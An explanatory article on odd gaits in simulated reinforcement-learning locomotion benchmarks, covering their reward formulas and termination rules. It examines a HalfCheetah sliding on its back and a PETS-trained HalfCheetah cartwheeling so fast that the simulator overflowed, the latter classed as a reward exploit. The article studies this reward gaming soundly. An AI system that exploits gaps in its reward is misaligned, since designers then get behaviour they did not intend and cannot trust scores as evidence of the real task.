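# Unnatural gaits and exploit behaviours in simulated locomotion benchmarks

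## The simulated bodies, their rewards and four kinds of odd gait

Simulated locomotion benchmarks are standard tests for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The program controls a simple jointed body in a physics simulator and earns reward mainly for moving it forward. Most of the literature uses five bodies: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Programs trained on them often learn gaits that no animal uses, and occasionally motion that would be physically impossible in the real world.

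Most stories about such behaviour circulate informally. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) is one attempt to record them, and collects 26 anecdotes of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. To judge any of these stories, a reader has to know what the simulated body can do and exactly what earns reward.

Training runs in a loop. At each time step, the program reads a list of numbers describing the body's state, and a learned rule, the policy, turns them into motor commands. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and returns a single-number reward. A series of steps from a starting pose is an episode, usually 1,000 steps long in these tasks, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Babadi, van de Panne and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization*, describe the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The policy is usually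 a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the return. In the standard setup, nobody shows the policy a correct gait, so what it learns about moving comes from the reward, the simulated physics and chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end in different gaits.

### The five bodies

OpenAI's Gym, a collection of test tasks, introduced its locomotion tasks in 2016. They run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator built for jointed bodies in contact with the ground. The Farama Foundation now maintains them in a successor called Gymnasium. The foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the robot models to about 2012, calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots, and says that hundreds if not thousands of papers use them.

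Hopper has one leg under a torso, with a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and three motorised hinges join these four parts. Walker2d has two such legs under one torso and so six motors. HalfCheetah also has six, three in a back leg and three in a front leg, attached to a rigid torso and head. These three bodies move in a vertical plane, so they can rise, travel forwards or backwards and pitch over, but they cannot turn or topple sideways. Ant and Humanoid move freely in space. Ant has a torso, four two-part legs and eight motors, stands 75 centimetres tall and weighs 911 grams. Humanoid has 17 motors, at the waist, hips, knees, shoulders and elbows, but none at the ankles, so it cannot push off with its feet as people do.

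The policy receives the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles and the matching velocities, but no camera images. By default it does not receive the horizontal position either, so it has no direct reading of how far it has travelled. Ant's observations also include contact forces, and Humanoid's include those plus masses, inertias and motor forces. The policy outputs one number per motor, between −1 and 1 (between −0.4 and 0.4 for Humanoid), which sets the torque at that hinge.

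The table's figures follow the Farama Foundation's documentation for *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* (version 5, the current version). The cost of full commands is the control weight multiplied by the sum of the squared commands when every motor is at its limit.

| Body | Moves in | Motors | Numbers sensed | Survival bonus per step | Control weight | Cost of full commands per step | Episode ends early if |
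|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | a plane | 3 | 11 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | torso at 0.7 m or lower, or tilted 0.2 radians (11°) or more |
| Walker2d | a plane | 6 | 17 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | torso height not between 0.8 and 2.0 m, or tilt of 1 radian (57°) or more |
| HalfCheetah | a plane | 6 | 17 | none | 0.1 | 0.6 | never |
| Ant | space | 8 | 105 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0 m |
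| Humanoid | space | 17 | 348 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.27 | torso height outside 1.0 to 2.0 m |

### What the reward pays for

All five tasks use the same basic formula for the reward at each step:

reward = (forward weight × forward speed) + survival bonus − (control weight × sum of squared motor commands)

The forward weight is 1 for every body except Humanoid, where it is 1.25. Speed is in metres per second along one fixed direction. Ant and Humanoid also receive a small penalty when they strike the ground hard.

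HalfCheetah has the simplest reward, since it has no survival bonus. Suppose it runs at 10 metres per second with all six motors at full command. The speed reward is 10 per step. Each squared command is 1, so the sum is 6, and a control weight of 0.1 makes the penalty 0.6 per step. The net reward is 9.4 per step, or 9,400 over an episode of 1,000 steps (50 seconds of simulated time). The penalty removes only 6% of the speed reward. Going from half to full command on every motor raises the penalty from 0.15 to 0.6, so it increases the net reward whenever it adds more than 0.45 metres per second. The penalty therefore does little to discourage violent movement in a body that is already running fast.

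The reward formula also leaves out posture. The policy receives the torso's angle as an input, but a cheetah on its back gets the same reward as one on its feet if both travel at the same speed with the same commands. HalfCheetah also has no termination rule, the condition that ends an episode early in the other four tasks, so the episode continues even if the cheetah flips over.

For the other four bodies, the termination rule and the survival bonus work together. A fall carries no immediate penalty, but it ends the episode, so the policy loses everything it would have collected in the remaining steps. Without the bonus, an untrained policy whose control penalty exceeded its reward for movement would receive a negative reward at every step, and it would do best by falling at once. But the bonus also rewards staying upright without going anywhere. A Humanoid that does this for 1,000 steps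 collects 5,000, minus its control penalty. To earn another 5,000 from movement, it would have to run at 4 metres per second throughout.

The rules are also only a rough test for falling. Ant's rule checks the height of the torso but not its orientation, so an Ant on its back passes as long as the centre of its torso stays 20 centimetres off the ground. Humanoid's rule also checks only height, and its reward does not depend on which way the body faces.

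### Four explanations for an odd gait

A strange gait can have any of four explanations, and each requires different evidence. Reward gaming is one of them, though retellings often use it to explain every case.

A local optimum is behaviour that small changes make worse, although a quite different behaviour would get more reward. Learning algorithms are prone to stop at local optima because most of them change the policy a little at a time. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, an early set of 31 control tasks that included versions of these bodies, noted that penalties for falling and for large commands create local optima early in training. Before a body can travel any distance, standing at the start or diving slowly forward may be the best behaviour within reach. To show that a gait is a local optimum, someone has to find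 one that gets more reward under the same reward function and physics, for instance by repeating the run with other seeds or another algorithm. Even if twenty runs all end in the same gait, a better one may exist that the algorithm never reaches.

In a reward exploit, the odd behaviour gets a higher return than the intended one because the reward omits something the designer wanted. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), who described a rival set of tasks built on MuJoCo in *DeepMind Control Suite*, remarked that it is surprisingly easy to write tasks that learners can solve by unexpected strategies, which they called "cheats". Identifying an exploit requires comparing the returns for the odd and intended gaits. HalfCheetah sliding on its back is an exploit if it gets a higher return than upright running, and a local optimum if upright running gets the higher return. Identifying an exploit also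 requires some record of what the designer wanted, which often contains little detail. The documentation for HalfCheetah, for example, gives the goal only as running forward as fast as possible. A further check is to add the missing term to the reward and train again. Babadi and colleagues added a similar term as a precaution in five of their six tasks, penalising departures from a standing pose, which is a common way of preventing unnatural movement in computer animation.

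A simulator fault is motion or reward that an error or approximation in the physics makes possible. Simulators compute motion in short time steps, and Tassa and colleagues trace most instability to the errors this introduces. Shorter steps are more stable but take more computing, so every task has to balance the two. Learning algorithms are good at finding the weak spots. The computer graphics researcher Karl Sims wrote as early as 1994 that any bug that leaks energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". Changing the physics while keeping the reward fixed can separate a fault from an exploit, which the return alone cannot do because faults can also earn a high return. If the gait disappears when the time step is halved, or if the body gains more energy than its motors put in, the simulator is at fault. Moving the policy to a different simulator is a weaker test, because a small difference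 in friction may make a legitimate gait fail there.

Some gaits merely look odd to people. The reward has no term for grace, and the bodies are not those of animals, so the best solution for a Humanoid without ankle motors need not resemble human running. Tassa and colleagues accept this for their own humanoid, listing running backwards or sideways among the possible solutions. No direct test exists for this explanation. It is reached by elimination, when the physics holds up, nobody has found a gait with a higher reward, and the behaviour goes against no known wish of the designer. A single video is no better evidence for this explanation than for the other three.

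Tassa and colleagues did some of this checking in advance for the Control Suite by running a variety of learning algorithms against every task and revising each design until they judged the physics stable and not exploitable. For tasks in the benchmarking set, they also required that at least one algorithm solve the task correctly. These checks help, but only against exploits that the algorithms available at the time could find.

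### The learning algorithms

Five kinds of algorithm come up in the cases that follow.

- Policy gradient methods run the current policy, estimate which small change to its weights would raise the expected return, and make that change. REINFORCE, TRPO and PPO belong here.
- Off-policy actor-critic methods reuse stored experience to train a second network, the critic, which predicts the return of an action, and then shift the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are the usual examples.
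- Random search perturbs the policy's weights at random and moves them towards the perturbations that scored well.
- Planning in a learned model first trains a network to predict what the body will do next, then searches for commands that lead to high predicted reward.
- Quality-diversity search keeps a whole archive of policies, each the best found so far for its own style of behaviour.

Because of these differences, a strange gait can be evidence of different problems depending on the method. A method that improves one policy in small steps can get stuck in a way that an archive of many policies may avoid. A planner can also go wrong because its learned model of the physics is inaccurate.

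### One name, several tasks

A report that "Hopper" or "Humanoid" did something strange is incomplete without the version, because several families of tasks share these names.

The Control Suite has its own cheetah, hopper, walker and humanoid. Tassa and colleagues keep every reward in these tasks between 0 and 1 and never end an episode for a fall. The cheetah's reward is its speed in metres per second divided by 10, and it stops rising at 10 metres per second, whereas Gym's cheetah is rewarded for any further speed. The Control Suite cheetah also has no control cost, so full motor commands carry no penalty.

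*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) shows how much such differences matter. It compares the returns of the same algorithms, over 30 seeds, on Gym's Hopper and on the Control Suite's, which has an extra joint, a different reward and no termination rule. SAC solved the Gym task but struggled with the other. Two algorithms that learn a model of the physics, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC on Gym's Hopper but earned no reward on the Control Suite's. To test whether the missing termination rule caused the gap, Voelcker and colleagues also removed the rule from the Gym version. MBPO then did badly, but SAC and ALM earned about as much as before, so the rule explains only part of the gap.

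Their last test used DIAYN, an algorithm that ignores the task's reward and trains a set of behaviours to be as distinguishable from one another as possible. Its inventors had reported a variety of dynamic skills on Gym's Hopper. On the Control Suite's Hopper, the body immediately moved into a fixed contortion and stayed there, with a different pose for each "skill". Static poses are easy to tell apart, and no rule ended the episode when the body fell.

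A third family runs on Bullet, a free physics engine, and dates from a time when MuJoCo required a paid licence. OpenAI released eight of these replacements for MuJoCo tasks under the name Roboschool, "re-tuned to produce more realistic motion". According to *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the Humanoid survival bonus is 5 in the MuJoCo version and 2 in Roboschool, which also penalises electricity use, joints pressed against their limits and foot contact. The related PyBullet tasks are reputed to be harder, which *Model-Augmented Q-learning* (2021) attributes to more realistic features such as an energy penalty. The physics also differs slightly, enough that *A framework for reinforcement learning with autocorrelated actions* (2020) had to retune the settings of standard algorithms. So if a gait common in MuJoCo doesn't appear in PyBullet,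 that alone doesn't show a fault in MuJoCo, because the reward differs as well as the simulator.

Even the MuJoCo tasks have changed over the years. In the 2016 benchmark by Duan and colleagues, HalfCheetah's control weight was 0.05, half the present value. The humanoids in that benchmark received a survival bonus of 0.2, compared with 5 in Gymnasium, so standing still earned far less. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, so lopsided gaits in those versions may be partly due to the unequal friction.

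Older versions are also still in use. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests on version 4 of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, and its formula for the Humanoid reward includes a contact cost. According to the Farama Foundation, a bug in that version kept the contact cost at zero.

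## HalfCheetah sliding along on its back

The best-known odd gait on these bodies comes from Alex Irpan's blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). The post, written while Irpan was a researcher at Google Brain, explains why the field's methods fail more often than its published successes suggest. In one clip, a HalfCheetah flips over and then moves forward on its back. Irpan writes that he found this very funny but that it wasn't what he wanted the robot to do, which implies that he trained the policy himself. The clip is therefore a first-hand report, unlike several other stories in the post, which Irpan labels as secondhand.

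The learning algorithm was Normalized Advantage Functions (NAF), which Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016. It adapts an older method, Q-learning, to continuous motor commands. Q-learning trains a network to predict Q(s, a), the return to expect after giving command a in state s, and then picks the command with the highest prediction. In a video game with a few buttons, the program can compare every option. With six motors that accept any torque in a range, it can't. NAF avoids the search by restricting the shape of the prediction:

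Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s))

For each state, the network outputs a value V(s), a list of six motor commands μ(s), and a matrix P(s), which sets how quickly the prediction falls as the command moves away from μ(s). The subtracted term is zero when a = μ(s) and positive everywhere else, so the prediction is always highest at μ(s). To explore, the program adds random noise to μ(s), stores the results and trains on them.

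### Irpan's account of the learning

Irpan offers a "best guess" at how training led to this gait, in five steps:

1. During random exploration, falling forward earned more than standing still.
2. Training reinforced this until the policy fell forward consistently.
3. The policy then found that a single large burst of force produced a backflip, which earned slightly more.
4. Training reinforced the backflip too.
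5. With the body now regularly on its back, the policy could learn either to right itself and run, or to move forward as it lay. Irpan guesses that the second was easier.

The reward formula makes the first four steps believable. The speed reward at each time step is the distance covered divided by 0.05 seconds, so it totals 20 points per metre of net progress over an episode. A flip that carried the body half a metre forward would earn 10 points, while running every motor at full command for five time steps would lose only 3.

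But by the same arithmetic, a HalfCheetah that shuffles along on its back at half a metre per second for the rest of the episode earns nearly 500 points. Almost all the reward for the behaviour in the video would therefore come from the shuffling rather than the flip. This suggests a shorter route to the same result, in which the body lands on its back by accident, the policy learns to shuffle from there, and flipping over becomes a habit only because shuffling earns reward. Irpan's video is compatible with either route.

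Saved copies of the policy from different points in training could distinguish Irpan's account from the shorter route. If Irpan's account is right, there should be a stage at which the policy flips reliably but then makes little progress. On the shorter route, the policy should gain some ability to move while inverted before it flips reliably. The torso's angle would also help, because the simulator records it as a running total, so a backflip and a forward somersault change it in opposite directions. Falling forward pitches the body nose-down and a backflip rotates it the other way, so Irpan's account requires the rotation to reverse between the second and third steps. Irpan's post includes no saved copies or angle records.

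HalfCheetah's body is capable of the flip. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) trained version 3 of HalfCheetah without any task reward, using an algorithm that looks for many distinguishable behaviours. It learned forward flips, backflips and triple backflips, although trajectories lasted only 100 steps and each motor was limited to five command levels. A body that can rotate three times can presumably also get off its back. Step five is therefore about which skill is easier to learn, and someone could test it by starting every training episode with HalfCheetah on its back and recording which skill appears first.

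### Local optimum or reward exploit

Irpan classifies this case as a local optimum. Irpan considers reward exploits, or "reward hacking", the exception, and thinks a policy much more often settles on poor behaviour because it explored too little before exploiting what it had found.

Testing this classification requires the returns of both gaits, but the post doesn't report the return for the filmed run or include an upright run for comparison. It also omits the number of seeds, the settings and the version of HalfCheetah.

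A software bug could also explain the gait, since a bug can lead training to a poor gait even when the correct algorithm would have found a better one. Implementing NAF was one of Irpan's first projects at Google Brain. He expected it to take two or three weeks, but reproducing the published results took six because of several bugs. The post doesn't say whether the video dates from before or after the fixes.

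Adding a penalty for being upside down wouldn't show whether the slide was the highest-reward gait available or merely the first one that training found, because a large enough penalty would discourage it in both cases.

Better evidence comes from *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017), which used a different algorithm. It trained Gym's HalfCheetah with DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, and compared ways of exploring. With no added noise, or with noise added to the motor commands, the cheetah learned to flip onto its back and "wiggle" forward. With noise added to the weights of the policy network, it began the same way but later abandoned this behaviour and reached higher returns. The paper appeared in June 2017 and was last revised in January 2018, both before Irpan's post.

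This is close to the comparison that Irpan's case lacks. The body, reward and basic algorithm stayed the same, and a change in exploration led to a behaviour that earned more reward than wiggling. The inverted gait was therefore not the highest-reward behaviour available to DDPG. Irpan's classification probably holds for NAF too, since the task is the same apart from possible version differences, but this is an inference from results with DDPG. Plappert and colleagues don't state the Gym version or the number of seeds for this task, so we can't tell from their report how often the inverted gait appeared.

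OpenAI's *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017), which announced the work, reports that after 20 episodes of learning on HalfCheetah, the policy with weight noise scored about 3,000 and the one with command noise about 1,500. At 20 points per metre, those scores correspond to at least 150 and 75 metres in 50 seconds. The exploration method made a large difference, but the announcement doesn't link either score to a posture. Twenty episodes is also very early in training, so the scores don't show what an inverted gait earns once training has finished.

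The difference between the two kinds of noise suggests why a policy gets stuck on its back. Righting the body takes a coordinated push over many steps. Noise added to each command seldom produces one because it tends to change direction from step to step. Noise in the weights changes how the policy responds to each state, and this change persists across steps, so the body may behave differently for long enough for the policy to learn something useful. OpenAI gives this consistency as the likely reason for the better results.

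The escape also suggests that the term "local optimum" may not fit, since it implies that no small change to the policy would raise the return. A policy can also stop improving because its exploration never produces the experience it needs, even if a small change to its weights would help. Since adding noise to the weights was enough to escape the inverted gait, poor exploration may better explain why DDPG gets stuck. One test would be to make thousands of small random changes to the weights of a finished inverted policy and measure whether any of them raised the return.

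The risk of falling while running upright may make sliding more attractive. *GEP-PG* (2018), which used the same reward formula, found that performance dropped suddenly close to the best policies because a HalfCheetah running too fast might fall, and called this a "gradient cliff". A HalfCheetah already on its back has less far to fall, so its return may change more gradually as training adjusts the policy, though nobody appears to have measured this.

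### How the seed can decide the gait

Irpan's explanation implies that chance early in training matters a great deal. The random seed determines the network's initial weights, the exploration noise and the small random changes to the starting pose. In algorithms that reuse stored experience, it also determines which experiences are used in each update. The first useful forward movement may come from a push with the back leg in one run and from toppling over in another. Each policy then collects more experience of what it already does, so the two runs can behave more and more differently despite otherwise identical settings.

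Irpan gives a simple example from Reacher, where a two-part arm has to touch a target. In one failed run, the initial weights happened to produce very large commands, so the arm spun at high speed. Exploration would have had to produce several corrective commands in a row to stop it, but it never did.

Irpan's post also reports that on Pendulum, where a single motor has to balance a rod, seven of ten runs succeeded, with nothing changed but the seed. Irpan also cites published results for TRPO, a policy gradient method, on a HalfCheetah task with a sparser reward. The 25th percentile over ten seeds stayed close to zero, so about a quarter of the runs learned almost nothing. These results show that the seed can determine whether learning succeeds, but they don't include posture, so they can't show whether the seed also determines if HalfCheetah runs upright or slides.

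Researchers often cite two papers from 2017 to support the more general claim about seeds. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO and DDPG on version 1 of HalfCheetah and Hopper. They first varied one setting at a time, such as network size or the amount of data per update, and averaged five runs for each value. They then ran the best combination of settings with ten seeds and randomly split the runs into two groups of five.

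For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the average learning curves of the two groups were far apart. A two-sample t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. On Hopper the difference was not significant (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). The groups used the same settings, so the gap on HalfCheetah can only come from chance differences between runs. An average over five runs can therefore mislead, but how often this happens is unclear, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways and the paper reports only one. Islam and colleagues split DDPG runs in the same way and concluded that they could not get stable results from it on HalfCheetah or Hopper.

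Their HalfCheetah returns also varied with the length of training. Over five runs with the best settings, TRPO's average return rose from 3,576 after 500 iterations to 5,011 after 5,000, and DDPG's rose from 2,707 to 3,725. The standard deviations after 5,000 iterations were 444 for TRPO and 513 for DDPG.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-seed split for TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same t and p values. The two papers share three authors and almost certainly report the same experiment, so it should count only once as evidence.

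In the second paper, Henderson and colleagues report new measurements from five runs per algorithm on version 1 of HalfCheetah. They estimated a mean return of 5,037 for DDPG (95% confidence interval 3,664 to 6,574) and 1,255 for TRPO (999 to 1,464). They also compared three implementations of TRPO, each with the same network of two 64-unit layers, and found average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 after 2 million steps. Differences in code that researchers rarely report therefore changed the result as much as many deliberate changes of method do.

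Neither paper describes how HalfCheetah moved. The wide interval for DDPG could come from a mixture of upright and inverted runs, or from upright runs at different speeds. Henderson and colleagues describe the learned motion of one other body, Swimmer, a chain of links in a simulated fluid. Under some policies it curled up and flailed for a return of about 130, yet the learning curves still looked like progress. The paper recommends showing videos alongside returns for this reason. Without videos of the HalfCheetah runs, the seed experiments are good evidence that returns vary by chance, but they don't directly show whether HalfCheetah slid on its back.

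Selective reporting can also hide failures. Islam and colleagues noted that some widely used code included a search for the best seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later ran SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah with 30 seeds each. Averages over the best 5 runs were much closer to the original SAC paper's results than averages over all 30. This shows how a few good runs can misrepresent an algorithm, though it doesn't prove that anyone selected seeds for the SAC paper. An initial exploration phase also improved both algorithms significantly, which fits Irpan's emphasis on what a policy happens to experience first.

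### Related gaits in other experiments

Other first-hand descriptions of HalfCheetah's posture are scarce, and the closest ones don't clearly describe it on its back. In *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained policies on version 3 of HalfCheetah for 3 million steps each, using PPO, a policy gradient method. They write that the PPO policies were "always head-downward", which could equally mean that HalfCheetah ran nose-down on its feet or that it was upside down.

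Their experiment does test for a local optimum. Their method trains policies one after another and ends an episode early if the new policy's commands become too similar to those of an earlier policy, but it leaves the reward for movement unchanged. The policies trained this way ran much faster than those from ordinary PPO, and some ran head-down, some head-up and some level. So better gaits existed under the same reward, and plain PPO did not find them. The lowered head did not cause the poor performance, since one of the faster gaits had it too.

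The simulator can also change the usual gait. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) reports that the HalfCheetah in Brax, another physics simulator, normally pushed itself forward off its back knee, whereas the MuJoCo version typically runs on its feet. Letting the physics advance further between commands made this more pronounced. The Brax cheetah was not inverted, but its gait shows why reports need to name the simulator and its settings. Neither Irpan nor Plappert and colleagues report testing the inverted gaits with altered physics, such as a shorter time step, so their work doesn't show how much the slide depends on MuJoCo's treatment of friction.

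### How often current algorithms produce it

No published count of inverted HalfCheetah gaits under current algorithms appears to exist, although recent papers have trained enough policies to produce one. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) evaluated 21 seeds on version 4 of HalfCheetah, 11 with SAC and 10 with PPO, using the default settings of a popular software library. It excluded five seeds from part of the analysis because their returns were too unstable. A policy that flips over in only some episodes would produce unstable returns, but so would many other faults, and the paper doesn't describe the gaits.

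*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) looks more closely at a failed HalfCheetah run, the one seed of five that collapsed. Its policy used a slow, persistent form of control for 99.8% of its interventions, compared with less than 1% in the four healthy runs. The diagnosis is based on control activity and doesn't show what the body was doing. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) studies motion, on version 5, and finds that a trained policy cycles through repeating phases with fairly simple rules in each. It doesn't address how often training ends in a given posture.

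Counting these cases would be easy because the policy already receives the torso's angle. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), which used a modified HalfCheetah with motor commands five times as strong, defines the body as being on its back when its normalised orientation exceeds 2π/3 radians (120 degrees). Normalising matters because a HalfCheetah that has completed a full flip is upright again, although its running angle is 360 degrees. The paper labels the inverted states irreversible, which suits its study of when a learner should request a reset, but the triple backflips on version 3 suggest that the label doesn't hold for the body in general. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) used a stricter limit of 2.7 radians (155 degrees) to decide when an Ant was upside down.

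A researcher could therefore report, for each seed, the return and the share of steps that the body spent on its back. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) does something similar for Hopper and Walker, listing forward speed and torso height beside the return. These extra columns helped show that several methods on Walker matched the speed of an upright run by "scooting". A fixed threshold can mislead, however. Some of the paper's Hopper policies hopped upright in a deep crouch, and the hand-designed reward scored them as zero because their torsos were outside the permitted range of heights. A researcher who counts steps by torso angle would therefore need to check the count against a few videos.

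It would also need many seeds. If ten runs produced no inverted gait, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 such runs, the upper limit would fall to about 10%.

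## HalfCheetah cartwheeling until the simulator overflows

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that some of their HalfCheetahs cartwheeled continuously instead of running. The best of these received about five times as much reward as ordinary runners, and some moved so fast that the simulation stopped with a numerical error. Irpan's earlier video of a HalfCheetah moving on its back came with no reward figure for upright running.

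The team wanted to know whether automatic tuning could beat a human expert at choosing hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that researchers normally fix before training. It wasn't studying gaits, but the choice of tuning method seems to have affected which gait the HalfCheetah learned, so understanding the case requires some detail about both the learning algorithm and the tuning.

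### How PETS chooses motor commands

The learning algorithm was PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), from Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS plans in a learned model and has no policy network. It works like this:

1. For one episode, the program gives random motor commands and stores what happens.
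2. It trains five networks on the stored data, each on a different random resample. Given a state and a command, each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so their disagreement is a measure of how little the program knows.
3. At each time step, the program draws several hundred candidate sequences of commands and uses the networks to simulate each one 20 times.
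4. It keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this for a few rounds. This search is called the cross-entropy method (CEM).
5. The body carries out only the first command of the resulting plan. The program then reads the new state and plans again.
6. After the episode, the program adds the new data to the old and trains the networks again.

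The score of a sequence of commands is its predicted reward, averaged over the simulated copies:

score(a_t, …, a_{t+T}) = Σ_τ (1/P) Σ_p r(s_τ^p, a_τ)

Here τ runs over the time steps from t to t+T, T is the planning horizon, P is the number of copies (20), and s_τ^p is the state of copy p at step τ. With the expert's settings for HalfCheetah, PETS plans 30 steps ahead (1.5 seconds of simulated time) and tries 500 sequences in each of five rounds, or 50,000 simulated trajectories for every command executed. But Chua and colleagues report that it learned HalfCheetah with an eighth of the data that SAC needed and 1/125 of what PPO needed.

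This way of choosing commands makes a sudden change of gait easier. Unlike a method that adjusts one policy in small steps, PETS will start a tumble as soon as its networks predict that tumbling will move the body farther over the next second or two. The prediction has to be roughly right, though, and that requires data from earlier tumbles.

### Tuning with a population of runs

Zhang and colleagues tuned two groups of settings, usually one group at a time with the other kept at the expert's values. One group controls how the networks train: the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the number of passes through the data after each episode. The other controls the planner, including its horizon and the number of sequences it tries.

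One of their tuning methods was population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced as a way to change hyperparameters during training. In Zhang and colleagues' version for HalfCheetah, it works like this:

1. Forty training runs start in parallel with random hyperparameters.
2. Every five episodes, the program ranks the runs by their average return over the last three episodes.
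3. Copies of runs in the top 20% replace the bottom 20%. The copies include the network weights and the hyperparameters.
4. The program then changes the hyperparameters of the copies. In 75% of cases it adjusts the copied values slightly, and in the rest it draws new ones at random.
5. All the runs continue training, up to 300 episodes each.

Jaderberg and colleagues' paper left it unclear whether a copy should also inherit the stored experience. Zhang and colleagues copied the experience and also tested leaving it out. Without it, the average return of the top five HalfCheetah runs fell by 25% when they were tuning the planner and by 75% when they were tuning the network training.

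The second method, PBT with backtracking (PBT-BT), adds an archive of the best runs from any earlier point in training. At intervals, the program compares the current runs with the archive and replaces poor ones with randomly chosen archived runs. *Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method that returns to earlier network weights whenever performance drops significantly. PBT-BT also restores the earlier hyperparameters.

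For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used two methods that keep each run's hyperparameters fixed. Random search tries 40 random settings for the full 300 episodes each. Hyperband starts with more settings and drops the weaker ones after 33 and 100 episodes.

### What rolling earned

When Zhang and colleagues tuned the planner's settings, most PBT-BT and random search runs finished with returns of around 10,000. They describe the PBT-BT runs as having learned a fast running gait. When they used ordinary PBT to tune the network training, the top five runs averaged around 50,000, which they attribute to rolling.

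Converting these returns to speeds requires knowing the reward formula. Zhang and colleagues name version 3 of HalfCheetah and say that forward speed is the reward signal, but they don't give the formula. The standard reward at each step is the forward speed minus a control penalty of at most 0.6. According to the Farama Foundation, version 3 lets users change the weight of that penalty, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did. Their HalfCheetah has 18 inputs instead of the standard 17, so they changed the task in at least one way, though an extra input doesn't affect the reward.

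The uncertainty about the penalty hardly matters at these speeds. Under the standard formula, a return of 10,000 over 1,000 steps means an average speed of 10.0 to 10.6 metres per second, or about 37 kilometres per hour. A return of 50,000 means 50.0 to 50.6 metres per second, or about 180 kilometres per hour, which covers about 2.5 kilometres in 50 seconds. With no penalty, the speeds would be exactly 10 and 50 metres per second. If an overflow ended an episode early, the body must have averaged a higher speed to earn the same return.

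HalfCheetah's reward ignores posture and a fall doesn't end the episode, so the torso can turn over any number of times without penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as making the cheetah run as fast as possible to the right, so rolling is a reward exploit. The returns for rolling and running come from searches over different groups of settings, but the body and the task were the same.

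By the same comparison, ordinary running is the local optimum. Zhang and colleagues come close to saying this when they explain that they dropped PBT-BT from their later experiments because it can get stuck in local optima.

There is less evidence about how often the body rolled. The paper says that "some" of the tuned runs rolled and mentions "a few well performing agents", but it gives no count and no measurements of the torso's rotation. It reports the distribution of final returns, but these don't always distinguish rolling from running. A return of 50,000 is hard to explain by running, but a return of 15,000 could come from very fast running or clumsy rolling.

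The top five runs may not be separate discoveries, because PBT copies successful runs and all five could descend from one that happened to learn to roll. A follow-up test gives better evidence of repeatability. The team took the best settings from each search and trained PETS again with five seeds. On HalfCheetah, runs with the tuned settings got up to ten times the reward of runs with the expert's settings, and some of these new runs also overflowed the simulator.

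### How backtracking may have prevented rolling

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between PBT and PBT-BT to how backtracking handles a drop in return. An agent learning to roll falls over at first, which lowers its return. Backtracking then replaces that run with an earlier one that performed well, before the agent can learn to cartwheel.

Suppose a run scores 8,000 by running, then begins to tumble and drops to 5,000. Ordinary PBT keeps it if at least a fifth of the other current runs are doing worse. PBT-BT also compares it with the best runs from all of training, and by that standard 5,000 may count as a failure. If the run survives and learns to roll, PBT copies its weights, settings and experience to other runs. The experience gives those runs the data they need to predict a cartwheel, which probably explains part of the large drop Zhang and colleagues saw when they stopped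 copying it.

This explanation is plausible, but three of the paper's other results complicate it.

When the team tuned the planner, most random-search runs also ended at around 10,000, although random search has no backtracking to replace a run when its score falls. So runs can fail to discover rolling even without backtracking. Backtracking may still have removed the few runs that were about to discover it, but copying could also explain much of PBT's advantage.

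Backtracking may not have prevented rolling when the team tuned the network training. The graph of those searches has four curves, one for each tuning method, and four labels reading "Simulation Broken". If each curve has one label, the simulator also overflowed in runs with backtracking, and HalfCheetah was presumably rolling by then. The paper's explanation refers specifically to planner tuning, where HalfCheetah did learn to run normally with PBT-BT.

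In the follow-up test with five seeds, the fixed settings from random search and Hyperband did better on HalfCheetah than the changing schedules from PBT and PBT-BT. Rolling therefore doesn't seem to require a population or settings that change during training. When the team tuned all the settings together with twice the compute, PBT again did worse than random search and Hyperband.

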